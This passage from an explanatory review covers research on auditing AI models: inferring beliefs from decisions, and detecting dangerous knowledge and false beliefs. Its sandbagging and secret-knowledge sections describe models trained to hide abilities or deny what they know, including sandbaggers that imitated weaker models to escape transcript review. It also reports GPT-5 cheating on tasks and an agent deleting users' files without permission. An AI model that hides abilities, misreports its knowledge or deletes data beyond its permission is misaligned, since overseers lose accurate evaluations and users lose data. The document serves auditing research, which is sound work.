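| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |
| Heart disease, all models | 16.3% |
| Fever, all models | 2.1% |

Results varied widely around the averages. Adding the decision reduced DeepSeek-R1's error by 22% on heart disease but slightly increased it on crying. The improvement was clearly above zero in only half of the 16 combinations. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, the improvement was 0.00%, so a failed sufficiency test doesn't by itself mean that the missing information is worth having. Correcting the stated probabilities to better match real frequencies didn't make the models pass the test.

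On the monotonicity test, nine combinations were strictly consistent and six were at least weakly consistent. Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly failed, though by a small margin (−0.011). None of the nine strict passes was on diabetes.

The researchers also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with one another. If half of a group smokes, and a model gives smokers a 30% risk and non-smokers a 20% risk, it should give a 25% risk to a member of the group whose smoking status it doesn't know. The models broke this rule by much more than a statistical program trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, so a model's probabilities can guide its decisions even when those probabilities are inconsistent.

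### One belief behind sixteen answers

The sufficiency test treats a single stated number as the belief, whereas Smolin and Wilder treat that number as one noisy measurement among several. For each case, they infer a latent belief z, a number between zero and one, from many of a model's answers about that case. If the model acts as though it has a belief, z should predict answers they didn't use to infer it.

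The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model considers whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two versions of a social science experiment gave the higher average result.

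Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, a rating on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. Another asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve described four decisions in three ways each. For example, the model might read that it should screen if the probability is at least 10%, that missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless screening, or that a bet wins 9 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. In all three versions, anyone who wants the best average result should screen or take the bet only if the probability is at least 10%.

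For a yes-or-no decision on prompt j, the chance of "yes" follows a response curve:

log[ P(yes) / P(no) ] = αⱼ + βⱼ × log[ z / (1 − z) ]

βⱼ sets how sharply the model switches from "no" to "yes" as z rises. It must be positive, which enforces the monotonicity condition. The switch occurs where log[z / (1 − z)] equals −αⱼ/βⱼ. Similar curves describe the five-point answers. The numerical answer varies around z, which gives z the scale of a probability. The 16 answers are independent given z, so z must account for all the correlation between them.

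### Inferring a belief from four bets

Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely a model thinks it is that a parcel will arrive late. The auditor offers four bets, each of which wins r points if the parcel is late and loses 1 if it isn't. Earlier cases have shown that the model switches exactly where each bet breaks even, at 1/(r + 1), and that β is 2. The formula then simplifies to

P(accept) = x / (1 + x), where x = [r × z / (1 − z)]²

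To keep the arithmetic short, consider only three possible beliefs, 5%, 15% and 40%, and treat them as equally likely beforehand.

| Points won if late | Breaks even at | Chance of accepting if z = 5% | If z = 15% | If z = 40% | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 | Accepts |
| 9 | 10% | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.97 | Accepts |
| 4 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.88 | Declines |
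| 2 | 33.3% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.64 | Declines |

Multiplying the chances of the four answers gives 0.087 for a belief of 5%, 0.390 for 15% and 0.043 for 40%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become probabilities of 17%, 75% and 8%, and the average belief, weighted by them, is about 15%. The auditor can use these probabilities to predict a new answer. If the auditor tells the model to warn the customer when the chance of a delay is at least 10%, and the same curve applies as for the 9-point bet, the model should give the warning with a probability of about 65%.

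Suppose the model accepts the 19-point and 4-point bets but declines the other two. These choices are inconsistent, because the 9-point bet it declined is better than the 4-point bet it accepted. The estimate stays the same, because when the curves are equally steep it depends only on the number of acceptances. But the fit is worse, since these answers are only a fifth as probable as the original ones. An auditor who looked only at the estimate would miss the inconsistency, so the method should be judged by whether it predicts new answers.

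### How well the latent belief predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on some cases and tested them on others. They predicted all 13 decisions from the three probability answers, and the probability answers from the decisions. For the most capable of the nine models they tested, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Scores broadly rose with the models' general ability, and weaker models scored much lower.

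Adding a second latent number for each case didn't detectably improve the predictions, and neither did using more flexible curves. For the best models, the predictions also carried over to new situations. When the researchers fitted the curves on two domains and two descriptions of the decision, then predicted answers to the third description in the third domain, the ranking was close to perfect and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation.

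An auditor may not need 16 prompts. With the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined, though with weak models it had much less.

The researchers also applied a version of the sufficiency test to the inferred belief. For highly capable models, the decisions contained little information about the true outcome beyond that belief, on average below 5% relative to how common the outcome was. This fits the small gaps that Yamin and colleagues found for their strongest models, and suggests that combining many answers recovers some of the information that a single stated number leaves out.

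### Framing effects

The fitted curves also show where a model switches. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would switch at 10% in all three versions of the 10% decision. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in this comparison, came closest. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B switched at different points for descriptions that should have been equivalent, and often accepted a bet only at a higher belief. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, because a risk-averse model would do the same.

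A framing effect therefore doesn't show that a model has no belief. Suppose a weak model accepts the 9-point bet only when its belief is above 20%, but screens patients when its belief is above 10% if the problem is described in terms of costs. If its belief is between 10% and 20%, it screens patients but declines the bet, which looks contradictory. Both choices are still predictable from its belief, because the curve for each description accounts for the different thresholds.

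Because of this flexibility, the model that halves its stated probabilities would also fit well. An auditor would find that it switched at about half the instructed probability in every description, which is a useful warning sign. But the auditor couldn't tell from this whether the model was understating its beliefs or was readier to act than its instructions allowed.

The prompts may also make coherence easier than it would be in ordinary work. Each one asks the model to reason before it answers, and many give it a probability or a set of odds to compare with. A strong model can estimate the probability in its reasoning and then use it to calculate which option to choose. An agent repairing software has no such reminder that its next command depends on a probability. Smolin and Wilder say the next step is to look beyond one-off decisions.

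### One model, many runs

Language models usually generate their reasoning partly at random, so two runs of the same model on the same case may reason differently and reach different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases per domain. For each case they generated five pieces of reasoning, without asking the model to settle on a number. They then made five copies of each piece and asked the model for a probability separately for each copy, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

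The reasoning a copy started from accounted for about half of the variation in answers to a given case. In a further experiment, the researchers gave all 16 prompts to copies that started from each piece of reasoning. Answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, sometimes much better, but they had some predictive value even when the reasoning differed. So the model as a whole has tendencies acquired in training, but each run can form its own belief.

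A model's reasoning can lead it to different beliefs in different runs, which complicates any comparison between what it says and what it does. Suppose the model concludes in one run that a parcel has a 20% chance of being late, and in another that the chance is 40%. An auditor asks for the probability in the first run and, in the second, offers a bet on the parcel being late that breaks even at 30%. The model says 20% in the first run and accepts the bet in the second, although its behaviour is consistent within each run. Such differences between runs could also contribute to a failure on the sufficiency test, if the model noticed something in a patient's record when making the decision but missed it in the other run.

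Asking for both answers in one conversation would avoid this problem, but the model might choose whatever matched the number it had just written. Copying only the reasoning that comes before the model settles on a number avoids both problems.

### Bets that contradict stated confidence

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence of a gap between what models say and what they do. The study tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It measured each model's confidence that an event would happen, then gave the model the market's probability and $100 to bet. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely should bet on it if the market's probability is 45%, and against it if the market's probability is 75%.

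No model bet on the side implied by its confidence more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models mostly bet on the wrong side. Most of the models clearly understood the task, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin that the market had mispriced. The models were also not choosing sides at random, because they made similar choices when the researchers changed the utility function the models were told to maximise.

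A sensible model might adjust its estimate after seeing the market's probability, which is new information. That could explain a smaller bet, but it doesn't easily explain a bet on the wrong side. A model that moves from 60% part of the way towards a market probability of 45% is still above 45%, so it should still bet on the event. If it adopted the market's figure completely, it would have no reason to bet either way, although the prompt required it to bet.

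One of the confidence measures is a more likely source of error. The researchers asked the model to answer "T" or "F" and read off the probability it gave to each letter. A model that thinks an event is 30% likely might be almost certain to answer "F", because "F" is more likely to be correct, and its measured confidence in the event would then be close to zero. If the market probability were 10%, the model would be right to bet on the event, but the researchers would count the bet as a contradiction. Letter probabilities matched real frequencies far worse than the other measures. But the models also bet inconsistently with the probabilities they stated in words, so this error can't explain all of the inconsistency.

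Two other experiments found milder gaps. In one, models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate and in a few cases absent. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should defend the answers it is most confident in. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44.

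Across all the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with how well a model did the task, but only 0.17 with how well its confidence matched its accuracy. These figures are rough because they come from seven models, but they suggest that a model with accurate confidence may still not act on it. Pal and colleagues suggest that the measures may miss the belief the model acts on, or that the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. They think both probably contribute.

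Other studies of bets and abstentions point in different directions, partly because they measure different things:

- *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models to name fair betting odds for their own answers. With a short prompt, GPT-4o gave even odds 81% of the time, which suggests that it misunderstood the question.
- In a small pilot with fictional money, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) found that bets of at least 40,000 coins were about 99% accurate and tiny bets much less so. The size of a bet can therefore be informative even if nobody asks for a probability.
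- *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was informative, but that they kept answering when heavy penalties for mistakes made it better to abstain.
- Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, studied four models that don't reason before answering. Each gave an answer and its confidence, then decided whether to commit the answer to a user. The reported confidence was more closely related to this decision than to whether the answer was right.

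Kumaran's result is a reason to be cautious about the monotonicity test, because a number that measures how ready a model is to act will rise and fall with the model's actions, whether or not it reflects what the model believes about the world.

### Priorities inferred from choices

A model may also misjudge why it made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. In one task, the model had to pick the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years, given ratings for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

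The researchers then estimated a weight for each attribute from the model's choices. Suppose one level of efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and one level of safety has a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, A's advantage is 1.5 and B's is 2. The model is therefore predicted to choose B, mainly for its safety. Because the researchers set the goal, one can read these weights as the model's beliefs about what leads to a good outcome, though they may also reflect the model's own preferences.

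Across four model families and three subjects, the weights predicted 80.4% of choices in new problems. The model named the attribute with the largest estimated influence only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches are minor, because two attributes may matter almost equally. The model named a different attribute 42% of the time in the quarter of problems where the top two attributes were closest in influence, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

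To see which account was better, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the description in 314 cases where the accounts disagreed. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. At least in simple comparisons like these, an auditor would therefore learn more about what drives a model's decisions from its choices than from its explanation. The explanations weren't arbitrary, though. When the researchers replaced durability with the thickness of the label's border, the models almost never named border thickness as the reason.

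Freedman and Toni call these stable priorities "superficial beliefs". They claim only that the models behave as if they had these priorities when making one kind of decision, and don't show that the priorities connect to a wider view of the world.

### Why the results can agree

Differences in model ability explain part of the apparent contradiction between these findings. Pal and colleagues tested older models, while the strongest model in Smolin and Wilder's study was GPT-5.6 Terra. The weaker models in that study also predicted poorly and were susceptible to framing effects.

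Whether a model's decisions follow from its stated beliefs also depends on how much it reasons. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with a known right answer and distinguished wrong beliefs from decisions that don't follow from the stated beliefs. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made neither kind of error. With reasoning turned off, its decisions often didn't follow from its beliefs, and even when given the probability, it chose the right action only 87% to 90% of the time. On harder problems, the best reasoning models made errors mainly because their beliefs were wrong.

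The studies also set different standards. The invented models in this table would each pass some of the tests and fail others.

| Invented model | Sufficiency test | Monotonicity test | Does one latent belief predict its answers? | Do its bets match its stated probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10% | Fails | Passes | Very well | Almost always |
| Wants twice the fair odds before it will bet | Passes | Passes | Very well | Not when the odds are only slightly in its favour |
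| States half the probability it believes | Passes | Passes | Very well | No, it bets too readily |
| Forms a new belief in each run | Fails | Passes on average | Less well | Often not |

In one study, models' apparent preferences also depended on how they were tested. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to the stated choices of each of seven models. The rankings predicted 94.4% of further stated choices, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

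Developers can also train models to be more coherent. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) studied six small models. In one problem, the penalty is 100 for supporting a student unnecessarily and 1,000 for failing to help one who then drops out, so support is the better choice if the chance of dropping out is more than 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. The models often acted against the probabilities they had stated. They also changed those probabilities when shown the penalties, although the evidence about the student was the same. Under Friedman and Duede's distinction between acceptance and belief, a stated probability that changes with the stakes looks more like acceptance.

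The researchers trained each model to keep its original probability and take the action that followed from it. This made the models substantially more coherent, and the improvement often extended to subjects and descriptions they hadn't seen in training. The training targets were the models' own probabilities, not the true outcomes, so a model could learn to act consistently on a false belief.

Training can also improve a model's decisions without improving its stated beliefs, as happened when Sun and colleagues rewarded a model only for good decisions. A developer who rewards an agent only for results could therefore end up with one whose stated probabilities are less and less useful for inferring how it decides.

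## Detecting dangerous knowledge

Dangerous knowledge is information or know-how that would enable serious harm, such as the missing step in a hazardous procedure or a way past a security control. An auditor can't rely on asking an agent about such knowledge, because an agent's statements can be a poor guide to how it acts. The auditor can instead set tasks that the agent is very unlikely to complete without the knowledge. Success is strong evidence that the agent has it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the agent may have planned badly, refused or deliberately held back.

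### How much a test result proves

Suppose the auditor writes 20 questions about a restricted subject, each with four possible answers. An agent that guesses gets 5 right on average and has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of getting 14 or more. A score of exactly 14 is about 7,500 times as likely from an agent that can answer 70% of such questions as from one that guesses. If the agent must be one of these two kinds, and the auditor initially thought there was a 30% chance it had the knowledge, that score would raise the chance to more than 99.9%.

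Random guessing may be the wrong baseline. If general education lets an agent rule out two of the four answers every time and it guesses between the other two, it will get 14 or more right about 6% of the time without any restricted knowledge. The agent may also have seen the questions in training. The auditor can guard against both problems by writing new questions and also giving them to a comparable model that lacks the restricted knowledge.

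Now suppose the auditor searches for the knowledge and finds nothing. The prior is again 30%, a knowing agent would reveal its knowledge in 60% of searches, and an ignorant agent never appears to have it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent has the knowledge is now

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 0.146

or about 15%. One failed search has halved the auditor's suspicion, which still leaves a lot of suspicion if the possible harm is serious. If only 10% of searches would expose a knowing agent, a failed search lowers the probability from 30% to just 28%.

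Whether repeating the search helps depends on what the 60% means. If each search has an independent 60% chance of exposing a knowing agent, a second failure lowers the probability to about 6% and a third to below 3%. But the 60% could also mean that this kind of search always exposes six knowing agents in ten and never exposes the other four. In that case, the probability stays at 15% after the first failure, however many times the auditor repeats the search, and a different kind of search would be more useful.

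A very low score can be suspicious. An agent that guesses has only a 0.3% chance of getting all 20 questions wrong, so a score of zero can suggest that it recognised the right answers and avoided them. Suppose the auditor initially put the chance of deliberate avoidance at 1%, and expected an agent doing this to score zero half the time. A zero would raise that chance to about 61%. A faulty answer key or a program that misread the answers could also produce a zero, so the auditor should check for these first. An auditor who tests 300 agents that guess should also expect about one zero by luck.

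This check only catches clumsy avoidance. An agent that got five questions right would look exactly like one that guessed.

### Mapping what an agent can do

A question set also covers only what the auditor thought to ask about. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses its own tests. The program needs a simulator it can reset, a way to instruct the agent, and a vocabulary of simple facts for describing each situation, such as "the robot has the key". It produces a list of what the agent can bring about, under what conditions, and how likely each outcome is. In one example, a robot with a vacuum cleaner and enough charge is told to clean a room. Half the time it cleans the room and runs its battery flat, a quarter of the time it cleans the room and ends up at the charger, and a quarter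 of the time it runs its battery flat without cleaning the room.

The program starts by moving through the simulator at random and noting which facts change, since each change is something the agent might be able to cause on purpose. It then keeps two models of the agent. Suppose the program has seen a robot fetch a key once, with a full battery and the door open. The pessimistic model predicts that the robot can fetch the key only in that exact situation. The optimistic model predicts that it can do so in every situation except those where the program has seen a different result. The two predictions differ when the battery is low, so that case is worth testing. If the robot succeeds, the program adds the new situation to those where the pessimistic model predicts success. If the robot fails, the program removes that situation from the optimistic model's predicted successes.

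To find good tests, the program searches for instruction sequences on which the two models' predictions differ as much as possible. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences and focuses on the promising ones. The agent carries out each test 25 times, and the program updates both models. It stops when 20 tests in a row reveal nothing new, or when time runs out.

Bramblett and colleagues prove that when the two models agree, they match the agent's true capabilities, provided that the vocabulary can describe those capabilities and the tests have produced every possible outcome in every situation. If the vocabulary has no term for copying a restricted file, the map can't show that the agent copies one. The testing condition is hard to meet, because a side effect that occurs on 2% of attempts has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 25 runs.

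The researchers compared their method with a program that gave instructions at random, and measured how far each map's predicted probabilities were from the agent's observed behaviour. Their method's error was about 60% lower for a GPT-4.1-mini agent in a small world of keys and doors, and about 20% lower for a simulated robot arm controlled by a small Llama model. In one world of stacked blocks, the random program needed 19 times as many instructions to reach the same accuracy.

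The maps also showed some odd limitations. The GPT-4.1-mini agent fetched a blue key from the south-west of its world 80% of the time when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started near the key. An auditor who put the agent next to the key to make the test easy would have concluded that it couldn't pick the key up. The robot arm put the green block on the yellow one only about 6% of the time, and 40% of the time it picked up the whole tower instead.

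The program returns the pessimistic model, which Bramblett and colleagues consider safer for situations that nobody has tested. That is right for someone who needs the robot to do a job reliably, but an auditor worried about dangerous abilities should prefer the optimistic model, because it keeps every ability that the tests haven't ruled out. The method also assumes that the agent tries to do what it is told. If the agent holds back, both models will represent its reluctance as inability.

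### Knowing something and being able to use it

An agent's capabilities don't always show what it knows. A robot can open a safe with 1,000 possible combinations by trying them all, without knowing the right one in advance, but if it succeeds on the first try, it almost certainly knew the combination. Another robot might know the combination but have a gripper too weak to turn the dial. It would fail to open the safe, yet it could still tell someone the combination, or use it after an upgrade. An auditor checking for dangerous knowledge therefore has to consider this second robot, though an auditor concerned only with what an agent can do today may ignore it.

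Language models can also fail to use information they have. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It saw the whole grid as text at every step and could move in four directions. The researchers analysed 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions.

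The researchers had access to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from those activations where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes' outputs gave a probability for each possible state, and the researchers treated these probabilities as the agent's belief. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much the agent valued each state.

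With a belief and a set of values, one can split the agent's regret into two parts. Suppose a robot is 70% sure that it is in corridor A and 30% sure that it is in corridor B. In A, turning left is worth 10 and turning right is worth 4. In B, left is worth 2 and right is worth 8. On average, left is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and right is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2. If the robot knew which corridor it was in, it could always choose the better turn and would average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. Suppose it turns right. Its expected regret is

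9.4 − 5.2 = (7.6 − 5.2) + (9.4 − 7.6) = 2.4 + 1.8

The robot loses 2.4 by not taking the best action given its own belief (the belief-action gap) and 1.8 by not knowing where it is (the value of perfect information). Better sensors would remove only the second loss.

Okcu and colleagues calculated both parts for moves the model made without reasoning and for moves it made after reasoning. The "new states" columns cover the 762 decisions in states that weren't in the probes' training data.

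| Average per decision | All, before reasoning | All, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its decoded beliefs, but it also made those beliefs less precise. In new states, the probe's best estimate was within one square of the agent's true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

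These numbers depend heavily on the probes and the estimated values. The model could see the whole grid, so some of the uncertainty may come from the probes rather than the model. Before reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new states, compared with 25% for picking one of the four directions at random. A poor estimate of what the agent values could look like a failure to act on its beliefs. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the gaps before and after reasoning may not be on the same scale. The gap still shrank at every softmax inverse temperature they tried.

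Other results in the paper more directly support the idea that the model has information it does not use. In a separate four-room world, the researchers trained the same kind of value estimate on the best moves instead of the model's own, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contained enough information to work out the best move, though a trained probe may extract information in a way the model never does. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately.

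Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to see which move it favoured and what it reported about the grid. The favoured move changed 682 times, but a report switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct, so the model often abandoned a good move without any visible change in its beliefs about the grid.

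An auditor who infers beliefs from such an agent's moves will sometimes conclude that it doesn't know about a wall that it can describe correctly. (Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test detects the reverse case, in which choices reflect information missing from the stated belief.) An agent can therefore honestly fail a practical test for dangerous knowledge and still have knowledge that it would use if given a different prompt or more time to reason.

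### What internal access adds

Okcu and colleagues built on Project Telos, an earlier study of the same model by some of the same researchers. Project Telos used probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the whole grid, including the walls, and compared each move with the best moves on the real and reconstructed grids. About 83% of the model's moves were correct on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been correct on the reconstructed one. The probes let an auditor attribute over half of the mistakes to a wrong picture of the grid, while behaviour alone would have shown only that the model had made them.

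That share may be too high. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal equally well, so a wrong move has a fair chance of matching a slightly wrong map by coincidence. The share was highest, at up to 88%, in small and medium-sized grids with few walls, where such coincidences should be most common.

Project Telos also placed a key in grids that had no locked door. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The model may have wrongly believed that it needed the key, or it may have learned from games and stories that keys are worth collecting. A probe that locates the key on the model's internal map can't be used to tell which explanation is right, so separating beliefs from preferences remains a problem even with internal access.

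Finding information inside a model also doesn't show that the information controls what the model does. When Okcu and colleagues pushed the activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than when they pushed in a random direction. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that recommended its second choice worked far better. The model switched every time if it had been less than 70% confident in its eventual move. An auditor who decodes dangerous information from a model's activations has good reason to investigate further, but hasn't shown that the model could act on that information.

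### Models that deny what they know

To find out how well an audit works, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds:

- one gives hints about a secret word but never says it;
- one follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal what the instruction says;
- one gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that it knows the user's gender.

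The researchers first confirmed that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that were hard to do without them. For example, when asked questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, the third model did far better than the original model, which scored close to chance. Such success is strong evidence that a model has the knowledge, and an auditor would look for the same evidence.

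A second, smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret from the output of one investigative technique at a time. The most effective techniques in all three settings used only text. In one technique, the researchers wrote the opening words of the secret-keeping model's answer, as if it had already agreed to reveal the secret, and let it continue. In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, reasoning that it might have learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. With techniques that examined the model's activations, the auditor guessed correctly more often than with simple baselines, but less often than with the best text techniques.

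This is encouraging for black-box auditing, with some reservations. The auditor knew that there was a secret and what kind it was, and for the user's gender it only had to choose between two answers. Many commercial services don't let an outsider write the beginning of a model's answer or ask the model for the user's next message. The models also kept using what they knew. The third model's advice showed traces of the user's gender, even though each answer looked unremarkable on its own. A model that stopped using its knowledge during an audit would leave no such traces.

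### Models that hide an ability

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could detect it. One team trained five models, all of which could have distracting habits such as using too many double negatives. Two of them underperformed on some evaluations unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers prove that the ability existed, and a model counted as sandbagging only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points.

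A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks, without knowing the password or how many sandbaggers there were. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and classifying all three honest models as sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

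The team accused half of the sandbagging models and all of the honest ones, so in these results an accusation was no evidence of sandbagging. Five models are far too few for a reliable error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. But the false accusations show that an auditor also needs to test a search on honest models, or a suspicious result will mean very little.

Reading transcripts had mostly worked in an earlier practice game, in which the first team made little effort to hide anything. In the real game, the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so they made the same mistakes as a model that lacked the ability. A check for improbably low scores would not have flagged them. Asking the model to write the user's side of the conversation, which had worked well on secret knowledge, didn't help here. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one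 sandbagger across many tasks. But they also gave false alarms on honest models with distracting habits, and the team using the probes found it hard to know when to trust them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example of the task restored both sandbaggers to full performance. The team found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes improved honest models too.

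| Access | Models that use a secret but deny it | Models that hide an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Best results in all three settings | Couldn't reliably distinguish hiding an ability from lacking it |
| Internal activations | Helped, but less than the best text techniques | Caught one sandbagger, with false alarms on honest models |
| Further training | Not part of the study | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but also improved some honest models |

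The false alarms matter less if the auditor only wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability. A single example can hardly teach a model a whole subject, so if its score jumps after training on one, it probably had the ability already. Whether the model was hiding the ability or misunderstanding the task is a separate question about its honesty. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure what a model can do.

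The recommendation can be hard to apply to dangerous knowledge because, in the study, the training example had to come from the same task. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, neither restored the hidden ability nor revealed it. The study used examples from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, but an auditor who suspects that a model knows something no one else does has no correct answer to train it on. The auditor also needs permission to train the model, which black-box access normally excludes.

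Real sandbagging might be easier or harder to detect than this. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about it. A model that chose to underperform without such training might reveal this in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to detect, or might resist the auditor's training, which would make it harder. Both sandbagging models were also made from the same original model, Llama 3.3 70B.

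### When an audit finds nothing

Auditors of commercial models don't know in advance whether there is anything to find. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one such audit, in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an AI system review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. It also caught many cases in which the model cheated on its tasks. This shows that the review could detect misconduct when there were signs of it in the reasoning, which makes the lack of evidence for sandbagging more informative. It doesn't show how often the review would catch a model that kept its intentions out of its reasoning.

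Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies more heavily on the absence of evidence. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among its limitations, the report acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

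METR published an assessment of that argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had been shown to work. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Some examples that the company left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

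In terms of the earlier calculation, the reviewers doubted that a search like Anthropic's had anything near a 60% chance of exposing a problem. If the chance is really 10%, finding nothing should hardly change anyone's mind, and the case for low risk has to rest on other evidence. That evidence could reasonably be limited capability, since a model that can't carry out a complicated plan is less dangerous whatever it intends. But saying that a model lacks an ability is also a claim that something is absent, so it is only as strong as the tests behind it. Those tests need a good chance of revealing an ability that the model isn't showing.

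Developers could measure that chance by planting known secrets and hidden abilities in copies of their models, mixing these with unaltered copies, and counting how often their auditors tell the two kinds apart. Taylor and colleagues' game is a small version of this experiment. Text-based methods did poorly in it, but a developer that repeated it with many more models could replace the invented 60% with a measured rate.

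## Detecting false beliefs

In most situations an agent with a false belief acts just like a well-informed one. An auditor who suspects a false belief therefore has to find a choice where it makes a difference, and the test has five steps:

1. State the suspected belief precisely enough to be true or false.
2. Find a choice on which the true belief and the false one recommend different actions.
3. Fix what the agent gains or loses from each outcome, and keep this the same throughout.
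4. Observe what the agent does.
5. Give the agent the correct information, change nothing else, and observe again.

### An agent that deletes the wrong file

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* mentions several users who found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files without their permission. An OpenAI employee replied that such incidents are very rare and result from unsafe configurations. Neither account explains what the model believed the files were.

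Suppose an agent has the job of freeing space on a company's server, and it deletes a file that turns out to be the only copy of the accounts. The auditor suspects that it took the file for a duplicate. To find out, the auditor restores the server and sets the payoffs. The agent gains 1 point for deleting a duplicate, loses 9 for deleting an original and gets nothing for leaving the file alone. For 0.2 points it can first compare the file with the backup, which always gives the right answer. If p is the agent's probability that the file is a duplicate, its options are worth:

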